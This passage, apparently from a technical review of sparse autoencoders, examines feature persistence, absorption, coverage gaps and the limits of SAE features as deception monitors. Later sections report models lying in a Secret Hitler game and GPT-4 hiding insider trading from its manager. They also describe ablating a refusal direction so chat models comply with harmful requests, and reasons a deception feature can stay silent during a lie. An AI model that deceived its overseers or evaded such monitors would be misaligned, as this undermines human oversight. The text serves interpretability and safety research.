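Nobody knows *M*, and it is probably far larger than any dictionary. The main practical result is therefore what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. As a dictionary grows, it should recover more atoms, starting with the most common in the training text.

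They explain it with a vocabulary game. Someone with room for very few words sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own. That takes a second word, "nosidewalk", to make "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary now has as many words as it would with "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a tree on its own takes two words instead of one. The person therefore has a reason to adopt the ordinary words.

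In the theorem, *p* is the share of texts that contain an atom, with atoms numbered from the most common down. A dictionary of size *m* contains a close match for atom *i* if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The sum covers all atoms beyond the *m* most common, and *C* does not depend on *m* or *M*. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and more atoms pass. The result holds for any well-behaved dictionary that has *K* active features and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. It also requires that no atom always appears with another.

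The recovery principle is compatible with Till's example because the two treat sparsity differently. In Till's example, a feature for a compound of two common properties displaced one for a rare property because the compound lowered the sparsity penalty. The theorem has no such penalty and only limits the number of active features. If that limit is high enough for every text, the compound has no advantage, while a feature for the rare property reduces the error. The principle therefore depends on choosing the right limit.

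The guarantee is also weak. If the *i*-th most common atom occurs in proportion to 1/*i*^1.5, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the cube root of dictionary size, so making a dictionary eight times as large only doubles the number. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem gives no useful guarantee when frequencies fall more slowly than 1/*i*. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues found that activation frequency fell with exponents of only 0.74 and 0.57 between the 100th and 10,000th most active features. SAE features may not correspond one to one with atoms, but if atom frequencies fell this slowly throughout, the theorem would guarantee little about them.

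### Persistence across sizes and training texts

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that a search engine, for example, can find texts with similar meanings. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million such vectors. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the number active for each vector rose with SAE size, from 32 to 128.

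If atoms exist, many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of Gemini features and 69.4% of Nemotron features had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one in each of the five larger dictionaries. Comparing activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. When only the seed changed, 87% of the Gemini features at this size had a match, so features reappeared across sizes not much less often than across seeds.

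The result was weaker for the smallest dictionaries, where only 59% and 51% of features persisted. Replacing the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary with one that had 128 active features, as the largest dictionaries did, lowered the share that persisted from 72.6% to 58.7%.

Common features were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. At the three sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a persistent feature was more common than a non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. But most theories would predict this pattern, because common features have more training examples.

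The second test varied the training text. The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on which two collections were compared. With principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%. This is good evidence that the overlap does not come merely from similar statistics in the texts. The upper end of the range needs some caution because one collection contained all the texts in the other four.

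A stronger version of the theory holds that different models share the same atoms. Between the largest dictionaries for the two models, about 11,000 pairs of features had activations that correlated at 0.7 or above, only 8% of either dictionary. With a threshold of 0.5, there were about 27,000 pairs (21%), including features for trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities.

### A parent feature that disappears and returns

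Earlier work found that general features split or develop gaps as dictionaries grow. The atomic theory's most surprising prediction is that they return once the dictionary has room for both the general features and their special cases.

Peng and colleagues tested this on first letters and two-letter prefixes of words, cities grouped by country and continent, and species names grouped from kingdom down to genus. For each category they chose the single feature that detected it best, then scored that feature on separate examples. Average scores at every level were highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. The continent test worked only after they embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of the city's name.

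The Gemini feature for words that start with "a" reappeared most clearly. The table shows the share of words in each of three groups that activated the best "a" feature.

| Dictionary size | Active features | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features covered most of the words in each group. The largest dictionary also had such features, but its general "a" feature covered the same words.

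However, the number of active features rose along with dictionary size. When the researchers used 128 active features at every size they compared, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. That fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about public SAEs, but it means the return of the "a" feature is not clear evidence for the effect of dictionary size.

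Their explanation uses a general property, "pet", with two special cases, "cat" and "dog". With room for one feature, the SAE learns a blend active on both animals. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no feature is active on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog".

If every property always has the same strength, though, the two-feature dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly with one active feature per text, so a third feature cannot lower the error. It helps only if the strengths vary separately, so that a text can be strongly about cats and only weakly about pets. The version of the recovery theorem for general and special properties assumes this. It also allows the special property to be stronger than the general one, which rules out exact absorption. If the "short" feature fully absorbed the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S"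 feature would need a negative activation whenever "short" was the stronger of the two, and SAE activations cannot be negative. In Chanin et al.'s derivation the two had equal strength, so the activation only fell to zero.

This may partly explain why the results differ from those on Gemma, where absorption in most SAE types got worse as the number of features rose to 65,000. The inputs also differ, since Peng and colleagues embedded each word on its own, while the Gemma tests used a word inside a longer prompt. A word on its own probably has fewer other properties to take up the active places.

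### Days of the week on a circle

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven points around a circle, in order. The circle lies in a plane, which an SAE can cover without negative activations by using four features (right, left, up and down), with at most two active at once. Rotating all four features by the same angle gives another dictionary that reconstructs every point just as well. An SAE could also have one feature per day, or many features that each cover a short arc.

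There is good evidence that models use structures like this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports smooth curves or surfaces, which it calls concept manifolds, for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's output gradually.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found rings for days and months in Mistral-7B. They trained an SAE variant whose units are groups of directions instead of single directions, and one group preserved the whole ring of months. In prompts that called for a month name, removing the activation's component in that group's subspace cut the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%. Removing the component in the weekday group's subspace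 left it at 85%. So the model uses the month group's subspace for months, but this test alone doesn't show whether the subspace holds one circle or several separate atoms.

For a concept with *d* dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that an ordinary SAE needs ever more directions as the permitted error ε shrinks, if fewer than *d* features can be active on that concept at once. With *k* active, the number grows at least as fast as

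$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

For a circle with one active feature, halving the error at least doubles this lower bound on the number of directions. Once *k* reaches *d*, a fixed set of *d* directions is enough if activations can be negative, and 2*d* directions are enough if they cannot. With a sparsity penalty, extra directions can still lower the loss, as the "tennis final" feature did, but the proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

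Trained SAEs fall between the extremes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested five SAE types on Llama and found no small group of features that rebuilt a whole structure. Each structure was spread over many partly redundant features, which the paper calls dilution. For example, when the structure was calendar years, most SAEs had some features for years with the same last digit and others for years in the same decade.

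The paper suggests that features differ between seeds because a surface can be divided in several equivalent ways. This is plausible, and it resembles the finding that unstable features occupy a reproducible subspace. But the usual matching test would miss much of this instability. If two dictionaries each divide a circle into eight equal arcs and one is turned by half an arc, every feature still has a partner with a cosine similarity of 0.92, well above the test's threshold of 0.7. Yet if each feature is on inside its arc and off outside it, the correlation between partners' activations is only about 0.43. The atomic theory's figures for persistence by activation (60% and 66%) are therefore harder to explain this way than its figures for persistence by direction.

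Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce curved shapes too. They took all 366 calendar dates and found twelve month-related features in the largest Gemini dictionary. When they plotted the dates using only those features' activations, not their directions, the plot showed curved structure. Eight colour features gave a similar result for 374 colours. They chose both sets of features by inspection. The result shows that curved structure is compatible with atoms, but we would also expect twelve features that become active in turn through the year if a circle had been divided into arcs.

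The number of dimensions could distinguish the two readings. Twelve well-behaved month atoms cannot all lie in one plane, because any three directions in a plane can be weighted to cancel out. If months are atoms, their activations should spread over many dimensions, and a two-dimensional plot of the ring should miss much of the variation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* finds that a few dimensions describe its structures well, which favors surfaces for those concepts.

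### What larger dictionaries should show

Michaud and colleagues use one model to describe how an SAE allocates features to both kinds of concept. If all properties are separate and simply present or absent, the best dictionary learns them in order of frequency, much as the recovery principle predicts. A surface that occurs often changes this, because the SAE can keep assigning it features that would otherwise go to rare properties.

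Suppose the *i*-th most common property occurs in proportion to 1/*i*^(1+α), and the loss on each one falls as 1/*n*^β when *n* features cover it. If β is larger than α, the number of properties found grows in proportion to dictionary size *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many properties. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, which they consider more realistic, the SAE stopped adding features at about two per dimension. For a circle, that gives the four features described above. Variation in strength therefore supports the atomic theory here too, because it makes an SAE less likely to divide a surface ever more finely.

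The two accounts make different predictions about what happens as dictionaries grow.

| What to measure | If there are fixed atoms | If SAEs divide surfaces | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| General features | Return alongside the narrow ones | Give way to smaller and smaller regions | The "a" feature returned, but with more active features (Peng and colleagues) |
| Directions of related features | Move apart | Crowd together | Median similarity among "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 to 0.01 between 32,768 and 131,072 features (Peng and colleagues); Gemma Scope has few near-duplicates among active features (Michaud and colleagues) |
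| Features per concept | Level off | Keep growing, unless strength varies | 77 features in one Mistral SAE responded to month names (Dalili and Mahdavi), but this is a single dictionary |

The direction results favor the atomic theory, although the larger "a" dictionary again had twice as many active features. Supporters of the theory can also attribute unfavorable results to a poorly chosen training setting. For example, Templeton and colleagues' largest Claude dictionary still had clusters of similar San Francisco features, and Peng and colleagues infer that its sparsity penalty was too high. That may be right, but without an independent way to find the correct setting, supporters can blame the setting for almost any failure to recover a general feature.

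Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of concepts. Prefixes, countries and species have definite members, so a fixed list suits them, while ages, temperatures and colours vary continuously. A model could represent some concepts as atoms and others as surfaces. Dalili and Mahdavi designed their groups to allow for both, since a group can shrink to fit a concept with only one dimension. On GPT-2, the groups missed fewer members of families such as countries and animals than ordinary SAEs (23.9% average absorption, against 46.4% for the best ordinary type). They reconstructed activations slightly less well, and their labels scored lower on an automated test (83% against 86% to 88%), perhaps because one description must cover more variation.

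The evidence for atoms also comes from embedding models, which summarise a finished text. A chat model computes a new activation for each token and uses it to predict the next one, so its activations may have to represent properties that a summary does not, such as the model's position in a calculation. Peng and colleagues name the activations inside language models as the natural next test. Temperature would be a good concept to try there because it has no natural boundaries, except perhaps freezing and boiling. If SAEs with different seeds and enough active features divided temperature into features at the same points, that would be strong evidence for atoms. If those points varied from seed to seed but the features together covered the same range, the labels on individual features would describe divisions made by the SAE.

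## Concepts the model knows but the dictionary lacks

Sometimes a dictionary has no feature for a concept the model clearly handles. This leaves an analyst with nothing to label, unlike when features split, develop gaps or change with the seed. Coverage is the share of the model's concepts that have a feature in the dictionary, and it can be low even with millions of features.

### London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet

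Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in their dictionary of 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To search for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five features most active on the last token. The model then wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label identified the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature responds to. A label about mid-20th-century physicists would just qualify if it added "especially Feynman", but not if it added "such as Feynman".

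The 60% therefore depends on the search as well as the dictionary. The search would miss a borough feature that ranked sixth, had a poor label, or did not activate on that prompt because of absorption, but it would count a feature for only part of a borough as a success.

### How common a concept has to be

To find out which concepts get features, the researchers examined chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not.

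The chance that a concept has a feature follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of its frequency rises. It passes 50% at a frequency slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{alive}}}$$

*N* counts only "alive" features, which excludes the many that were never active in the researchers' sample. The three Claude dictionaries had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million alive features. A concept therefore had roughly even odds of having a feature in the smallest dictionary if the text mentioned it once per million tokens. For the other two, the frequencies were once per 2.7 million and once per 12 million. When the researchers rescaled the three curves by the number of alive features, they nearly coincided, and the threshold was similar in all four categories. If this pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion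 alive features to have the same odds.

Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible link to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*n*. If dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, a dictionary with *N* alive features would include concepts down to a frequency proportional to 1/*N*. The rule is harder to apply to a concept like deception, because no single word marks every instance.

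### A refusal feature that needed chat data

The Claude SAEs were trained on text much like the model's own training text, so the frequency rule could reflect how well the model learned a concept or only how often the concept appeared in the SAE's training text. In 2024, researchers separated these two explanations by training SAEs on different datasets for a single model, Alibaba's small Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat.

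They looked for the model's "refusal direction", which is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Earlier work had shown that removing such a direction makes chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The researchers therefore knew that the model represented this property and that a good dictionary should capture it.

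Two SAEs were trained with identical settings but on different data. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one from the Pile, a general collection that includes a lot of web text, and the other from conversations with chatbots. The chat-trained SAE reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately and with far fewer features. One of its features approximated the direction better than 32 features from the Pile-trained SAE.

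The most important features were also easier to interpret in the chat dictionary. Two of its top three features activated at the end of harmful requests, and the third activated at the end of harmless ones. In the web-text dictionary, the top feature often activated at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

For the steering test, the researchers took the feature in each dictionary closest to the refusal direction and removed its decoder direction from the model's activations at every layer and token. They then gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat feature's direction prevented more refusals than removing the web-text feature's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The web-text feature seemed to respond to harm in general, including words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Harmful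 subjects are fairly common in web text, but harmful instructions to an assistant are rare, so the difference between the two features fits the frequency rule.

The SAE's training text mattered more than whether it was trained on the base model or the chat model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

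The chat-trained SAE did worse on web text, where it explained 74% of the variance in activations, against 81% for the web-text SAE. On chat text, it explained 81%, against 75%. At a fixed dictionary size, changing the training text improves coverage of some subjects and worsens coverage of others. The experiment used one small model and one SAE per combination of model and text, so it does not show how reliably the refusal feature would reappear with another seed.

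### Concepts left in the reconstruction error

If a dictionary has no feature for a concept, some or all of the concept's contribution to the activation may end up in the reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear function of the activation could predict this error in 329 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

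A linearly predictable error suggests that the dictionary is missing features. Suppose the dictionary has no feature for a borough, and the borough's direction is perpendicular to all the others. The error then always contains the borough's component, in proportion to its strength, so a linear function of the activation can predict that component exactly. But if a TopK SAE has a borough feature and drops it whenever *k* other features are stronger, the error also depends on the strengths of those features, and a linear function can't fully predict it.

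The linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. In the middle layers, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same at a given sparsity level. Larger dictionaries learn more features, so Engels and colleagues infer that the features a dictionary hasn't learned are mainly in the predictable part.

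They checked this by training one new SAE on the predictable part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary and another on the unpredictable part. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its labels were about five percentage points less accurate. These differences support the inference but are too small to rule out missing features in the unpredictable part.

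A slower method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. If that part stays constant in larger dictionaries, enlarging the dictionary will never eliminate the error. Both the predictable and unpredictable parts affect the model's output, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved next-token predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

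A concept in an SAE's reconstruction error has no feature to label or monitor, but it can still influence the model's behavior. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, tested this on subject-verb agreement. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model should choose a plural verb such as "go". The researchers replaced the errors at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers, which removed any information specific to that sentence from those errors. The model kept only 13% of its normal performance on the task. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised performance to 75–85% of normal.

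This suggests that the errors contained information the model needed to compute those later features. A reader of the study proposed instead that removing the errors merely pushed the activations outside their normal range. But inserting errors from a contrasting sentence made the other verb form more likely, which would be surprising if the errors contained nothing about the subject.

A reconstruction can have low overall error and still lose a particular concept. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different concepts. In the simplest case, the activation has two components and each reconstruction damages a different one.

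Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra reward for preserving what linear probes can read. On average, these SAEs distorted the probes' predictions about 11% less than ordinary SAEs did, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The ordinary SAEs still preserved some probe targets better.

### Four reasons for a missing feature

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warn that a search for a feature can fail for several reasons. The concept may be rare in the SAE's training data, spread over many features, or left in the SAE's reconstruction error, or the model may not encode it linearly.

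These reasons can overlap. Rarity explains why training did not produce a feature, while spreading and error describe where the information went. All three seem to apply to the web-text dictionary for Qwen. Harmful requests were rare in the training text, the dictionary needed many features to approximate the refusal direction, and its reconstruction still lost part of that direction.

The best first step is to train a supervised linear probe on the raw activations, like the ones for first letters. The analyst can then train a second probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the same activations and compare the two probes.

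| Reason | Probe on raw activations | Probe on reconstructions | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in the SAE's data | Works | Varies | A feature appears after retraining on text where the concept is common |
| Spread over many features | Works | Works | A probe that can use only a few features does much worse than one that can use many |
| Left in the error | Works | Does much worse | A probe trained on the error itself works |
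| Not linearly encoded | Fails | Usually fails | A nonlinear classifier works |

The last row is the least certain, because a linear probe can fail even when the concept is linearly encoded. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes storing concepts as a sum of directions from reading them back with a linear function. When there are more concepts than dimensions, interference can prevent a linear readout even though the storage is linear.

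In a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity would need about 920 dimensions to recover the active concepts, while a linear method would need about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, enough for the first method but not the second. These figures are rough because they come from scaling formulas that leave out constant factors. They also apply to recovering the whole set of concepts, so a linear probe may still work for an individual one. If a nonlinear classifier succeeds, that doesn't prove the model represents the concept, since a powerful classifier may derive it from other information in the activation.

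A probe that succeeds on the raw activations may be detecting something about the prompt instead of the intended concept. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, controlled for this in a study of factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B failed to answer correctly. The model either refused or confabulated (gave a confident wrong answer). A probe on the activation just before the answer predicted which it would do, and was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question, such as its wording and subject.

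Kazei then searched a public dictionary of 32,768 features. One feature was active before every refusal, but also before 49% of the confabulations. When Kazei artificially activated this feature on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the most likely first word became the opening of a refusal every time. No feature marked confabulation in the same way. Kazei cautions that this does not show that the model lacks a signal for confabulation, since the search covered only one dictionary for one layer, and that dictionary explained only half the variance in these activations.

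The model may also have no internal state that represents confabulation. Kazei suggests that this model attempts an answer by default and refuses only when something triggers a refusal. If so, a probe could separate attempted answers from refusals by detecting refusal alone. The four reasons for a missing feature apply only if the model represents the property. The model's ability to list every borough is good evidence that it represents boroughs, but a wrong answer does not show that it represents that answer as a confabulation.

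### New concepts and new settings

A dictionary can capture some information about a concept absent from its training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained SAEs on an image model's activations for nine categories of picture and left out a tenth, the tench, a fish. Combinations of the learned features could still partly detect tench pictures. Templeton and colleagues describe a similar possibility for language, where features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

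A feature that detects a concept in familiar text could still miss it in a new combination of concepts. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others, and the SAEs often failed to identify which concepts were present. The main problem was that the SAEs had learned the wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a method that solves for the best sparse combination of the learned directions on each input did not fix the failures, but the same method worked almost perfectly when given the true directions.

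In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected features using questions about short passages, including some questions that the passage could not answer. On new questions of the same kind, the best individual features were about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for linear probes on the raw activations.

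Both methods gave uneven results on other kinds of question. Some features matched the probe on another set of passage questions but did badly on yes/no questions. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities' ages. Combining features improved accuracy on the original kind of question but was no better than the best single feature on the others.

Part of the problem was that the search missed features the dictionary did contain. At an earlier layer, the dictionary had good features for the yes/no questions, the celebrity questions and a set of solvable and unsolvable equations, but these were different from the ones Heindrich and colleagues had selected using the passage questions. An analyst who ran only the original search would have wrongly counted them as missing.

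## Deception features that stayed silent while models lied

A dictionary can contain a feature labelled "deception" that stays at zero while a model makes a false statement. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reported this for four features in a Gemma Scope dictionary. An analyst relying on those four labels would have missed most of the lies.

### A game that rewards lying

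DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to hidden factions. The model receives an invented transcript of the first five rounds and the role of Fascist Leader, whose side wins at once if the others elect it president. In round six, two players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. According to the rules, players may not lie in speeches, but nobody can check and the new president may pardon an offender. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

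All 38 models lied at least once, including models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the results are a poor guide to how often each one lies. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with two lies in ten trials. All six models that played a version about snails and slugs also lied, so the political theme was not necessary for lying.

The researchers then searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for labels related to deception. Four of the features they found were inactive during most of the lies:

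- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

Only feature 5665, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. However, it may have been responding to the game's secret roles, which appear throughout the prompt, rather than to the lie. The researchers do not report how often this feature was active when a model told the truth.

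The evidence that these features stayed silent is also thin. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not give the number of transcripts they checked or the activation values. In an appendix, they describe features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged" but don't explain whether they were active or only turned up in the label search. They report similar silence on some transcripts from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid from its manager that it had used an insider tip. But a Gemma Scope dictionary decomposes Gemma's activations, so this test can only show how Gemma processes a lie that GPT-4 wrote.

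The researchers call their findings preliminary and list further limits. Most models had too few trials for statistical significance. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the game does not show that they would lie without encouragement. Some models ran with reduced-precision weights, which may have changed the feature activations. The researchers also tried to stop the lies by steering deception features, with little success.

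### What separated the insider-trading answers

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. They sorted the answers into those that made the trade, those that found a trade without making it, and refusals, then compared each feature's average activation in the answers that made the trade with its average in the refusals. These two groups formed separate clusters in two-dimensional plots of the activations, and this held for dictionaries from two Llama models.

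The researchers sorted the answers by whether the model made the trade, though they describe this as separating deceptive answers from compliant ones. Making the trade breaks the rules but doesn't necessarily involve a false statement. The features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". An answer that places an order would probably activate such features whether or not the model represented anything about deception. The test therefore shows that a dictionary can carry information about a behavior without having a feature named after it, but not that the dictionary detected lying.

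### Whether the models were deceiving anyone

The deception features may have been correctly inactive, because the models may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve a goal. They doubt that the insider-trading scenario qualifies, because the prompt has the model play an elaborate character. An actor who plays a liar is not trying to mislead the audience. The same doubt applies to Secret Agenda, where the prompt tells the model that it is playing a game.

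However, there is some evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a false statement for its effect on the other players, although those players were fictional. Before its speech, it reasoned that the system could not verify its claim and that calling itself a Liberal was the best way to win votes.

One way to avoid the problem is to look for false statements instead of deceptive intent. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement the model believes to be false. The lies in Secret Agenda seem to fit, because the prompt gives the model its role and the model contradicts it in its speech. But a feature labeled "deception" could track intent, false statements or just text about betrayal.

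### From a silent feature to an honest model

The argument from silence is that a feature detects deception, the feature is inactive, and so the model is not deceiving anyone. It depends on four assumptions:

- The dictionary has a feature for this kind of deception.
- That feature is active on nearly all instances of it.
- The feature that the analyst is watching is the right one.
- The model uses the representation that the feature tracks when it deceives.

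The SAE may have no feature for first-person lies by an AI assistant, perhaps because they were rare in its training text. Such lies are probably much rarer in web text than news stories about fraud.

A deception feature may exist but fail to activate in some cases of deception. A narrower feature for games with hidden roles could absorb the general deception direction, just as the feature for "short" absorbed "starts with S". Combining concepts can also silence a feature. In simulations with ten underlying properties, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some features that were active for single properties went silent when two occurred together. The effect was weaker with 50 or 100 properties, especially in larger dictionaries.

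The label may be wrong or too broad. A feature labelled from passages about betrayal might respond to words such as "betrayed" and "lied", which a competent liar avoids. In one Secret Agenda speech, Gemma 2 claimed to be a Liberal and said it was committed to "open governance, transparency". A feature that responds to words about deceit would probably not activate on that sentence.

Finally, the model may deceive without using any general representation of deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer incorrectly whenever the user is called Alice. It may have learned only a response to the name, without representing what Alice will believe. They also compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without having any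 internal feature for them. In such cases, even a perfect deception feature would stay silent while the model deceived, because there would be no representation of deception to detect.

### How much silence should change the estimate

Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the feature, that the model is deceiving someone. Let *c* be the probability that the dictionary has a suitable feature, *r* the feature's recall, and *a* its false-alarm rate. The probability of deception after seeing that the feature is silent is

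$$P(\text{deceiving} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p\,(1 - cr)}{p\,(1 - cr) + (1 - p)(1 - a)}$$

Suppose *p* is 50%, *c* is 60%, *r* is 90% and *a* is 1%. If the model is deceiving, the feature is active with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and silent with probability 0.46. If the model is not deceiving, the feature is silent with probability 0.99. A silent feature therefore lowers the probability of deception from 50% to 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.99), or about 32%.

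These numbers are only illustrative. The 60% is the share of London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found features, and the share for kinds of deception could be much higher or lower. The next table varies coverage and recall and keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Coverage | Recall | Probability of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 32% |
| 60% | 100% | 29% |
| 100% | 50% | 34% |
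| 100% | 90% | 9% |

Perfect recall hardly helps if the feature may not exist, and full coverage is not enough if the feature misses half the cases. The formula also leaves out the last two assumptions, that the analyst has the right feature and that the deception uses the representation this feature tracks. If each has an 80% chance of being true, the first row rises from 32% to about 40%.

An active feature is much stronger evidence. With the numbers in the first row, it raises the probability of deception from 50% to about 98%. This result assumes a 1% false-alarm rate, which is optimistic for a feature whose weak activations often do not fit its label. With a 20% false-alarm rate, the probability rises to only about 73%.

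Repeating the observation adds little evidence. Suppose the model lies either in all of ten transcripts or in none, and the feature is silent in every one. Ten misses in a row would be extremely unlikely if the dictionary had a suitable feature with 90% recall, but if it has no such feature, silence is expected whether or not the model lies. The probability of deception therefore falls only to about 30%, barely lower than after one transcript. An analyst who finds a deception feature silent in thousands of conversations may not have learned much more than one who checked a single conversation.

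### How reliably features respond to text like their own examples

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature is active on new text that resembles its own examples, which is easier to measure than recall.

To measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers gave a language model 15 passages on which the feature was active and asked it to write ten more like them. For a feature active on sentences about watermelons, the model wrote new sentences about watermelons. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it is active. The method does not use the feature's label, so a bad label cannot lower the score.

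A low score could still mean that the new passages were poor imitations. To check this, people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples. They judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature.

Most features had high sensitivity, but the average fell as dictionaries grew. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline also appeared in seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a given dictionary size, sensitivity was higher when more features were active.

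A larger dictionary can still be better because it covers more concepts. In the formula above, raising coverage from 60% to 80% would more than offset a fall in recall from 93% to 86%.

Some features can be very unreliable even when features are reliable on average. In one dictionary of a million features, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

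The averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are, because the researchers left out features that were rarely active and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. These rules removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one. A feature for lies by an AI assistant could easily be rare enough to have been removed.

A feature can also have high sensitivity but low recall. If all of a "deception" feature's examples come from news stories about fraud, the new passages will be about fraud too. The feature could be active on all of them but never on a lie the model itself tells.

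### Sparse features compared with raw activations

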